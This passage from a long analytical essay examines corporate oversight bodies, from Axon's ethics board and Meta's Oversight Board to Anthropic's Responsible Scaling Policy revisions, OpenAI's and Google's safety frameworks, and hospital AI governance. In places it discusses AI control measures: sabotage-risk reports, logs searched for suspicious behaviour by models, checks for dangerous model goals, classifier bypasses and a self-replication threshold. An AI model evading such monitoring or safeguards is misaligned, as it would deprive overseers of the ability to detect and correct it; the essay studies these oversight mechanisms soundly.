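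Face recognition may also not have been the first contested decision. The resigning members said Axon had rejected their advice "on some prior occasions", without saying when or on what. If one of those refusals came before June 2019, the board lost a dispute before it won on face recognition. Either order fits a simpler account, in which Axon followed advice when it was easy to follow and ignored it when Smith cared about the outcome.

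### What the resignations achieved

Axon paused the project as the members left. Smith expressed regret at their departure when he announced the pause, so he already knew of the resignations, and the former members believe the resignations caused the pause. Public criticism of armed drones in schools probably contributed too. A vote and a unanimous plea had failed to stop Axon from announcing the project, but the company paused it within days of that announcement, once most of the board was leaving.

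But the board disbanded shortly afterwards. In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to advise on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls it independent, but The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* found that an Axon executive vice president led it and that, by September 2023, it had published neither reports nor operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports also seemed to have disappeared from the site.

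Smith remained interested in the plan after the pause. By January 2023 he was seeking support from teachers and policymakers, and The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* reported that Axon was expected to reintroduce the plan at a conference in Las Vegas. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones and ground vehicles for police and military use. Axon told shareholders that a drone might have replaced lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it had analysed, but did not explain the analysis when The Markup asked.

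Axon has since moved much further into drones, agreeing in November 2026 to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become its only distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada (SecurityInfoWatch, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*, 2026). The companies presented the deal as an expansion of a service that sends drones to emergencies, which is different from arming them. In 2023 Axon said it had no Taser drone for sale. The resignations therefore delayed the weapon, though technical problems and weak demand from schools could have delayed it anyway.

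They could not stop other companies. *Three US states to deploy 60mph drones armed with pepper spray* (Tyson, 2026) reported in July that a rival system, Campus Guardian Angel, was due to reach schools in at least three states that year. Its drones can smash windows and ram an attacker. Some members of Axon's board had worried that an Axon drone would open the market to products with fewer safeguards. The market opened without an Axon drone, which lends some support to executives who argue that their restraint changes little.

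### Face recognition returns

On 3 December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that recognise faces. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) described it as the first such test of Axon's cameras anywhere. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, and software from another company, Corsight AI, compared the recorded faces with a list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or otherwise high-risk and a list of 724 people with serious warrants. Trained staff checked the matches later, and officers did not learn of them in the street.

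Smith wrote of the 2019 decision, "We paused. But we never stopped working." *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) presented the trial as "early-stage field research" and "not a launch". Smith had defended the drone announcement in a similar way.

A trial of much better software could be consistent with the board's advice, since the board never asked for a permanent ban and said it would return to the question once the technology met certain conditions. But the board no longer existed to judge whether those conditions were met.

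| What the board wanted in 2019 | What was known when the trial began |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Smith called the technology "significantly more accurate"; Friedman asked Axon to publish its evaluations |
| Equal performance across races and other groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin |
| Open, democratic debate before adoption | The city's police commission had reviewed the plan in September; the public heard of it one day before it started |
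| Clear evidence of benefits | Gathering such evidence was part of the trial's purpose |

By Axon's own evidence, the software did not yet meet the condition of equal performance. Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea" but that this one lacked transparency and accountability (*AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, Daily Herald). Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its new council, but he did not say whether the council's members had approved the trial, objected or asked for changes.

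An outside regulator also failed to stop the test. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police force's assessment on the day it announced the trial, and warned that police did not have her approval. Police replied that the law required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for permission. During the trial, a fault stopped the matching for a week. As of April 2026, the force had not yet published its report, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

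When Axon (2026) announced its newest camera in October, it still did not list face recognition among the features, although the camera has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier ones. The 2019 decision, which has long outlasted the board that recommended it, therefore kept the technology out of police use on Axon's cameras for more than six years, and perhaps out of Axon's standard product for longer.

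The board may deserve only part of the credit. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, says it can also put face recognition on body cameras but has chosen not to use it to identify people proactively. Axon's board had no authority over Motorola, but both companies faced the same studies of racial bias and the same public opposition. Some large technology companies also stopped selling such software to police in those years. When the software improved and the opposition weakened, Axon tried again. This pattern suggests that shared conditions explain the companies' choices better than the board's precedent does.

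### Two quieter councils

DeepMind, Google's London AI company, appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers for its health business in 2016. The reviewers could examine the business's work, commission outside audits and publish an annual report, but they could not stop a project. They published criticism in 2017 and 2018, including questions about DeepMind's relationship with Google. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health business, and the panel ended because it did not suit the new structure. The panel had suffered no major defeat before then, and its record of polite, published criticism did not protect it from the reorganisation.

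OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI faced a dispute almost at once. OpenAI announced the eight-member council in October 2025, on the same day Altman said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The council could advise on the plan, but OpenAI kept responsibility for the decision. The company missed its December date, saying it wanted to improve how it estimated users' ages.

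That delay is poor evidence of the council's influence, because better age checks were also in OpenAI's interest. A published recommendation dated before the delay would help show whether the council influenced the decision. Without one, outsiders could not see the council's influence even if it had changed the company's mind.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, gave its Oversight Board both binding and advisory powers. Meta has to comply if the board rules that a post should stay up or come down, unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond in public if the board recommends a change of policy.

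The board published its first five rulings in January 2021 and overturned Facebook's decision in four of them. Restoring a single post takes Meta little effort or money, so these rulings revealed little about how it would react to one that required much more. One of the four did settle whether the board could rule after Facebook had reversed its own decision. Instagram had removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it contained nudity. Facebook restored the post after the board took the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway. If it had accepted the argument, Facebook could have avoided any unwelcome ruling by reversing its decision on the post in dispute.

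The first ruling with real political stakes came in May 2021. Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January, then asked the board to review the decision. The board upheld the suspension, but found that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite penalty and gave the company six months to replace it with one the rules allowed. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and wrote new rules for public figures during unrest.

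Scholars compared this with *Marbury v. Madison* because the board, like Marshall, gave the more powerful side the result it wanted while claiming authority over how that side must behave. The board also refused to make Facebook's decision for the company. The comparison fails in one respect, because Meta can rewrite its content rules whenever it likes, while Jefferson could not amend the Constitution by himself.

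In January 2025 Meta replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. That April, Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and asked it to assess their effects on human rights. Meta had obeyed the board's rulings on posts for four years, but the board could only advise on policy, and the main changes stayed.

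*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, reports more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable rate for advice, even allowing for the source. The figure would be more informative if the board weighted each recommendation by how much change it required, since a company can accept three small changes, refuse one large one and score 75%.

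The board's limited binding power has survived a major change of policy at Meta, which Axon's advisers did not achieve. It has probably survived partly because it is limited. Meta can tolerate losing any number of rulings on single posts, much as Yeltsin could tolerate rulings on individual rights. Yoshino and Lemos recommend binding oversight for AI companies too, with funding the company cannot withdraw and members it cannot dismiss without cause. A comparable power over AI would have to cover releases. Companies would be much less willing to grant it, because blocking a release can harm them far more than a ruling on a post.

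### What published reasons add

A decision given without reasons settles only one case. Kolter testified that his committee twice delayed an OpenAI model, but the next product manager can't apply those decisions because nobody outside knows which facts led to them. Published reasons identify those facts, so a product manager can work out in advance whether a new product has the same problem. They also let outsiders notice when a body or a company treats similar cases differently.

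Under the Oversight Board's charter, its earlier decisions carry weight in later ones, and Meta commits to applying a ruling to identical posts in similar circumstances where it can. A decision about one post can therefore affect thousands. But a ruling has this effect only while the rule behind it exists, and Meta can change the rule. The board partly avoids this problem by also judging Meta against international human rights law, which the company cannot change. It could therefore still criticise the 2025 changes on human rights grounds.

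Axon's board left a precedent of this kind in its 2019 report. Six years later, after Axon had replaced the board, a critic quoted by Biometric Update still cited the board's conclusion to argue against the Edmonton trial, though the argument did not stop the police.

When Smith made his announcement, board members had only begun to write their report on the drone vote and had not yet explained their reasoning to Axon. Smith could complain that they had resigned before the company "heard or had a chance to address their technical questions". Friedman and colleagues published the reasons seven months later, when there was no longer a board to apply them.

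Publishing the reasons earlier might not have changed his mind, because they were mainly about problems outside Axon's control. In 2019 the board had objected mainly to faults that engineers could work on, such as unequal error rates, so Axon could hope to satisfy it eventually. In 2022 the majority objected mainly to the state of American policing: weak discipline, officers shielded from lawsuits and thousands of forces that no supplier could vet. Axon could not fix any of that by redesigning a drone, so it had little to gain from returning to the board with a better version.

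## Commitments made in advance: responsible scaling policies

Axon's ethics board gave its opinion on the Taser drone when the chief executive already wanted to build it. Some AI companies have tried to settle such conflicts before they arise. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. A company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will release the model only with software that reliably blocks such requests.

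While a dangerous model is still years away, no product head has a launch at stake, so safety staff can secure terms they might not get later. Once the model exists, they only have to show that it has reached the capability stated in the policy, without arguing over whether safety is worth a delay. Engineers also know early which safeguards they will have to build.

All this depends on the company keeping its promise until the model arrives. A company that writes its own policy can rewrite it, and it has most reason to do so shortly before a condition is met, when it can see what it would have to give up to keep the promise. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it can then take back control and suffer little more than embarrassment. But a company may also rewrite its policy in good faith, because a promise made in 2023 about the models of 2026 rests on guesses, some of which will be wrong. Outsiders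 have to work out whether the company changed a rule because it had learned something or because the rule was about to constrain it.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

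The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help people make chemical or biological weapons. If a model was about to cross a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

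Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted a "forcing function", a rule that would make its staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching. It had also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that governments would have stepped in by the time models needed safeguards that no company could manage alone. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because the right safeguards were hard to specify for models still several generations away.

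Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to train or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of violations and interprets unclear passages. The officer also proposes amendments with the chief executive, and the directors approve them.

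In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A founder who is worried about a model can win arguments that an ordinary compliance officer would lose. But he also gains more than almost anyone from the company's growth, much as an owner would.

### Three days late

Anthropic's first recorded breaches of the policy were small. On the page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the policy, a review from October 2024 lists four shortfalls in the first year:

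- Staff had finished the latest round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- They had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's best performance, such as giving it several attempts.
- Tests in one field were not designed to show the required safety margin, which was meant to cover further growth in a model's effective computing power by a factor of six.

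Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. Publishing a list of its own lapses was also a good sign. But the company responded to the missed deadline by doubling the time allowed. Version 2.0 of the policy, issued the same day, required full tests every six months, or sooner if effective computing power had grown fourfold. Anthropic said the three-month cycle had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is plausible, but a product manager could still have concluded that Anthropic would relax an inconvenient rule if given a decent reason.

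Version 2.0 also removed one trigger for stricter safeguards before any model had reached it. The 2023 text required those safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint" that called for more tests, because Anthropic no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, required ASL-3. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company was developing models at the level below. Anthropic was then about two months from its first ASL-3 model, so the old promise would soon have required it to define the tests for ASL-4.

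One change in version 2.0, however, required staff to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, where before they had only to run tests specified in advance. This shifted the burden of proof onto the people who wanted to release the model. As in Aghion and Tirole's footnote, that shift strengthens a reviewer with little information of its own.

### The first trigger

The new burden of proof mattered in May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to launch Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but could no longer rule this out. It launched Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never activated before. These included *classifiers* (programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones), special access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who found ways around the blocks,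 and tighter security against theft of the model.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended a footnote about that security. Until then, the ASL-3 standard had required the company to protect its models against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from someone finding a universal way around the classifiers than from theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

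The argument is reasonable, and an outside regulator might have accepted it. But Anthropic, which would have had to meet the requirement, deleted it in the week before it applied. It is not publicly known whether the company could have launched on time under the old footnote. If it could not, it kept its commitment partly because it had changed the terms.

The activation was still a cautious decision made under uncertainty. Anthropic could have asked for another month of tests and released the model in the meantime, as companies often do when evidence is mixed. Instead, it built safeguards that it might not have needed, and it has kept them since.

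Anthropic's decision to apply the ASL-3 safeguards is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious conflict. By Anthropic's account, it could do this at reasonable cost. The safeguards did not stop the launch, and they block help with biological weapons, which hardly any paying customer wants. No public record shows that a product team opposed them, so the decision may not have been contested. As in the earlier worked example, a win that required so little sacrifice should hardly change what owners believe about their leaders.

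### Why a costly trigger goes undeclared

The next threshold concerned AI that does AI research. Under the 2025 policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to do for more capable successors. Anthropic therefore did much of the work that would have been required if it had determined that the model crossed the threshold.

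A company in this position has a reason to doubt evidence that its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose that declaring a crossing would cost it $500 million in delayed sales and extra security. Staying silent would cost it $1 billion in fines and lost trust if the model really has crossed and outsiders can establish this, and nothing otherwise. If outsiders would establish a real crossing 20% of the time, a company that is 60% sure its model has crossed expects silence to cost 0.6 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $120 million. Even if the company were certain, the expected cost of silence would be $200 million, still less than half the cost of declaring.

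The table shows how sure the company has to be before declaring becomes the cheaper choice.

| Cost of declaring | Outsiders find out 20% of the time | Outsiders find out 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| $50 million | 25% | 6.25% |
| $500 million | Never | 62.5% |

The figures are invented, and they leave out concern for the people the model might harm. That concern would make a decent company declare sooner. A company can also stay silent without anyone lying, because when tests are ambiguous, staff can sincerely prefer the more convenient reading or ask for one more study.

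Companies are more likely to make honest declarations when outside scrutiny is better or when declaring commits them to less expensive measures. However, less expensive measures usually provide less protection, because safeguards against serious threats tend to be expensive. The activation of ASL-3 fits the middle row of the table, where a company declares while still unsure. Going by the example, we should expect more trouble at higher levels, where the policy required safeguards that Anthropic did not know how to build.

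### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after its statement about Opus 4.6. Williams and Freund describe the main changes.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training and release | No promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections already in place | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by the most capable states' hackers | Part of the levels still to come | Recommended to the whole industry |
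| AI that automates research | Affirmative case once a model could do entry-level work | A higher threshold, and goals to pursue once it is met |
| Overall level of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer ought to do. It also adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates that the company does not treat as binding. The policy drops an earlier category for radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation.

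Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but these promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, the company will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its serious rivals can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If just one rival adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but won't necessarily delay.

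Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risks were low, but passing did not show that the risks were high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. An ambiguous result was enough for Anthropic to add its own safeguards, but a poor basis for persuading governments or other companies to do the same.

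Anthropic's second reason was competition. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Its third reason was that it might be unable to provide some of the safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes a security standard for AI models, SL5, meant to withstand the world's most capable hackers, and calls it "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made them easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

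The argument from competition is the most important of these and the hardest to check. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule in anticipation, so nobody found out whether the pause clause would have stopped a launch the company wanted.

### Was it a broken promise?

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise to pause was binding and then withdrawn it when it began to matter. The company's defenders can point to an escape clause in the old policy. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, had a much broader clause. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer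 had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act.

The promise had therefore been conditional for 16 months before version 3.0. That weakens the charge that Anthropic broke an absolute promise in 2026, but it supports the complaint that the company weakened the promise in a footnote in 2024 and didn't correct people who still thought it was absolute. The old clause had one advantage over the new text, which is that Anthropic would have had to identify a rival that was close to a threshold and poorly protected before using it, and others could have disputed that finding. The new text lets Anthropic go ahead without one.

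Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. If the pause clause had stayed, Anthropic would have been tempted to invoke the exception and argue that its models added little to the existing danger, even when they added a lot. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally, and in which it has to explain why it decided to proceed.

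They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed governments in a way that a long document admitting high risk will not. Other companies may cite the rewrite to weaken their own rules without offering anything in return. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

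Their case for honesty is convincing for safeguards that no company can provide alone, but less so for steps that were within Anthropic's power. Williams and Freund suggest two such steps: a minimum budget or staff for the roadmap's safety goals, and a vote by the directors before the release of any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could have adopted both when it gave up the promise to pause, and neither would have put it far behind a competitor.

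### A threshold met in a prospectus

Anthropic had amended the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.3, in May, narrowed the definition of AI that helps develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 revised the threshold for automated research.

This threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the former pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with a further speed-up likely to follow. Doubling the pace is a demanding standard because it means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow about 81-fold in a year.

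Version 3.1 clarified that the doubling referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Under Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed, even though AI would then be making an enormous difference. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the point at which AI improvement becomes self-reinforcing, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The revision fits that purpose, but it also made Anthropic less likely to declare the threshold met just as the company's measurements were approaching it.

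Outside reviewers doubted Anthropic's assessments from the start. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company argued that the danger from automated research was very low. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

In its next public report, in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the unpublished version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which saw both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's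 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR's wider study in the autumn drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) disclosed that the company had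 removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

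Declaring that a threshold has been reached based on a forecast is the cautious choice, because results from finished models show only how fast research was going months earlier. But Anthropic has not published the forecast, so outsiders cannot check it. The prospectus does not specify which models the company expects to speed up its research, by how much, or when.

Under the 2025 policy, a declaration like this would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards ready or to stop. Version 3.4 instead requires the company to pursue a set of plans, none of which obliges it to delay a model: ambitious research on security, comprehensive records of its AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by people or models, systematic checks of whether Claude has dangerous goals, and better internal attacks on its safeguards. These plans may well be useful, and Anthropic had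 begun some of them before November.

The declaration may not have made outside review compulsory. The policy requires such a review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important evidence. If Anthropic has met the threshold only because of what it expects from later models, this requirement may not apply until one of them arrives. In the example above, the burden of declaring had fallen from near the bottom row of the table to near the top.

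### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to hold the company to its public mission. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their main power is to elect some of the directors, eventually a majority. The scaling policy has also gradually given them a direct role in safety decisions.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether a model may go ahead, and the trustees hear about it afterwards. But the trustees and the directors must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to dangers others are already creating. Version 3.2, in April 2026, added a right to regular briefings, a right to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and a veto over who carries it out.

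The right to demand a review is probably the most useful of these. It gives part-time trustees a source of facts independent of management, which OpenAI's safety committee lacked for its first two years. The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive nearly the full report and may publish their criticism, within confidentiality limits. No public account shows that the Trust has yet demanded a review.

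The Trust's approval right has an obvious gap. Managers need the Trust's consent if they admit that a risk is high in absolute terms and cite competition as the reason to proceed, but not if they call the risk low, so they have a reason to call it low. Anthropic does promise in the policy to describe absolute risk candidly, and at least 200 employees see each report in full, so a badly distorted one would have many potential critics inside the company. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance saw the full text. Anthropic narrowed access because of its rapid growth.

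The trustees also cannot stop a change to the policy itself, because the directors only have to consult them. A Trust that chose most of the directors could in time get the policy it wants, but the prospectus makes this less certain. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, who hold a special class of share, to overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the Trust will control Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust resembles a body for good corporate governance more than one for AI safety.

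OpenAI's staff had no formal say when they revolted in 2023. If Mowshowitz is right, employees' support for the founders would count formally at Anthropic, so the trustees would have to publicly persuade the employees, who own shares, before a dispute began.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works much like Anthropic's early policy. Since a revision in April 2025, it has used two levels for each kind of dangerous capability. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development too. A group of employees reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders decide. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that the framework tracks.

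It also added an exception for competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This resembles the clause Anthropic had widened six months earlier, although OpenAI stated its version more openly and attached more conditions.

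OpenAI gave its first "High" rating in July 2025, for the biological and chemical abilities of ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. As with ASL-3 two months before, the company applied the safeguards as a precaution, without firm proof that the system could help a novice do severe harm. OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for hacking ability in February 2026. In each case the safeguards mainly restricted a small class of dangerous requests, and the product went on sale.

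The "Critical" level was a harder test, because the 2025 framework had not specified the safeguards for it. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. The level first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra, which it released the next month with a "Critical" rating for hacking.

The pause suggests that the framework, or at least the concern behind it, influenced OpenAI. But OpenAI had to decide what safeguards a "Critical" model needed while one was already in training, which an if-then commitment is supposed to prevent. When a commitment doesn't specify the safeguards, the company has to discuss them later, and people who want the model released take part in that discussion. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra more because of its researchers' judgement of the model's behaviour than because the model had reached a particular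 level.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels" and relies on early-warning tests meant to raise an alert well before a model reaches one. The framework mostly recommends safeguards for each level rather than promising them, and it stresses that many of them will protect society only if other developers adopt them too. Google therefore had less to take back than Anthropic, and its framework has attracted less anger.

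Even so, Google got into a dispute about a smaller promise. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public but published the accompanying safety document only weeks later, saying the release had been "experimental". Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking international transparency commitments it had signed in Seoul the year before. The published tests showed that the model had set off an early warning for hacking, though Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. As with OpenAI's joint safety board, the dispute was about whether making a model available counted as releasing it.

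### Did the first trigger protect the later ones?

Anthropic honoured its first trigger, ASL-3, in May 2025, but nine months later it withdrew the pause clause behind the later triggers. Largely the same people were in charge, which suggests that one good decision is not enough to establish a rule. The change is easier to explain by the burden of the requirements. Anthropic could meet those of ASL-3 but not those of the higher levels, or nobody knew whether it could.

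The early decision did have a lasting effect. Version 3.0 kept the ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic now promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. By 2026 the company had built the classifiers and hired people to run them, and removing the protections would have been a visible step backwards. This fits Pierson's account of how a path becomes harder to leave. The higher levels had no staff or software, and Anthropic could remove them with an amendment.

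Anthropic's habit of acting before the evidence is conclusive also seems to have survived. It promised and wrote a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 without first establishing that the model had crossed a threshold, and it relied on a forecast when it declared that the research threshold had been crossed. It has also met some goals that it does not treat as binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons classifiers in October 2026, nearly three months ahead of schedule. None of these steps required Anthropic to give up a launch, so they do not show whether it would still be cautious if it had to.

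The protections were also less complete than they looked. In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its estimate of the past risk as a result. Part of the promised protection was missing during those months, even though the commitment remained in force and nobody had argued for weaker safeguards or amended the policy to allow them.

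## Clinical owners: who can switch off an AI model in a hospital

Hospitals use AI models to predict which patients will fall seriously ill, and these models can fail unnoticed, as Anthropic's classifiers did. They learn patterns from past patients, so their warnings can become unreliable when new patients differ from past ones, even if the software stays the same. Someone then has to notice the problem and have the power to switch the model off.

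### Who is who

The *vendor* builds and sells the model, often as part of the hospital's electronic records system. The *clinical department* whose staff act on the model's warnings is usually its owner. The hospital's *AI governance committee*, typically a mix of doctors, nurses, data specialists and lawyers, is the safety body. The *treating clinician* sees a warning about a particular patient, decides what to do and is responsible for the result.

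*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework published in August 2026, makes the vendor responsible for supplying documents and updates, while the hospital remains responsible for authorising and overseeing the model. The oversight body should approve the model's intended patients, clinical owner and monitoring plan before anyone uses it. But the legal scholars Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* that it is unclear in the United States who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong.

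Clinicians and vendors also have power that no committee gave them. Clinicians can ignore a model's warnings without asking permission, so they may stop using a bad model long before anyone withdraws it. A vendor can offer a new model to hundreds of hospitals through software they already own. In 2025, 74% of hospitals that used predictive AI had models from their records vendor, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). A purchasing office can refuse to pay for unapproved software, but it has less leverage over a model that comes with a system the hospital has already bought.

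### How this differs from a product launch

A hospital that delays an AI model may lose patients whom the model would have helped, whereas an AI company's customers can usually manage with the old chatbot if the new one is two weeks late. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the standard example. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies in which each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. A department head who wants an alarm quickly may therefore be arguing for patients' safety, and a committee that blocks a good alarm can harm patients.

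The model is also often in use before the conflict starts. A committee can refuse a new model until its owner shows that it works, but once the model is in use, it stays on unless someone makes a case against it. By then, staff have built their routines around its warnings, and some may have stopped making the checks that the model replaced.

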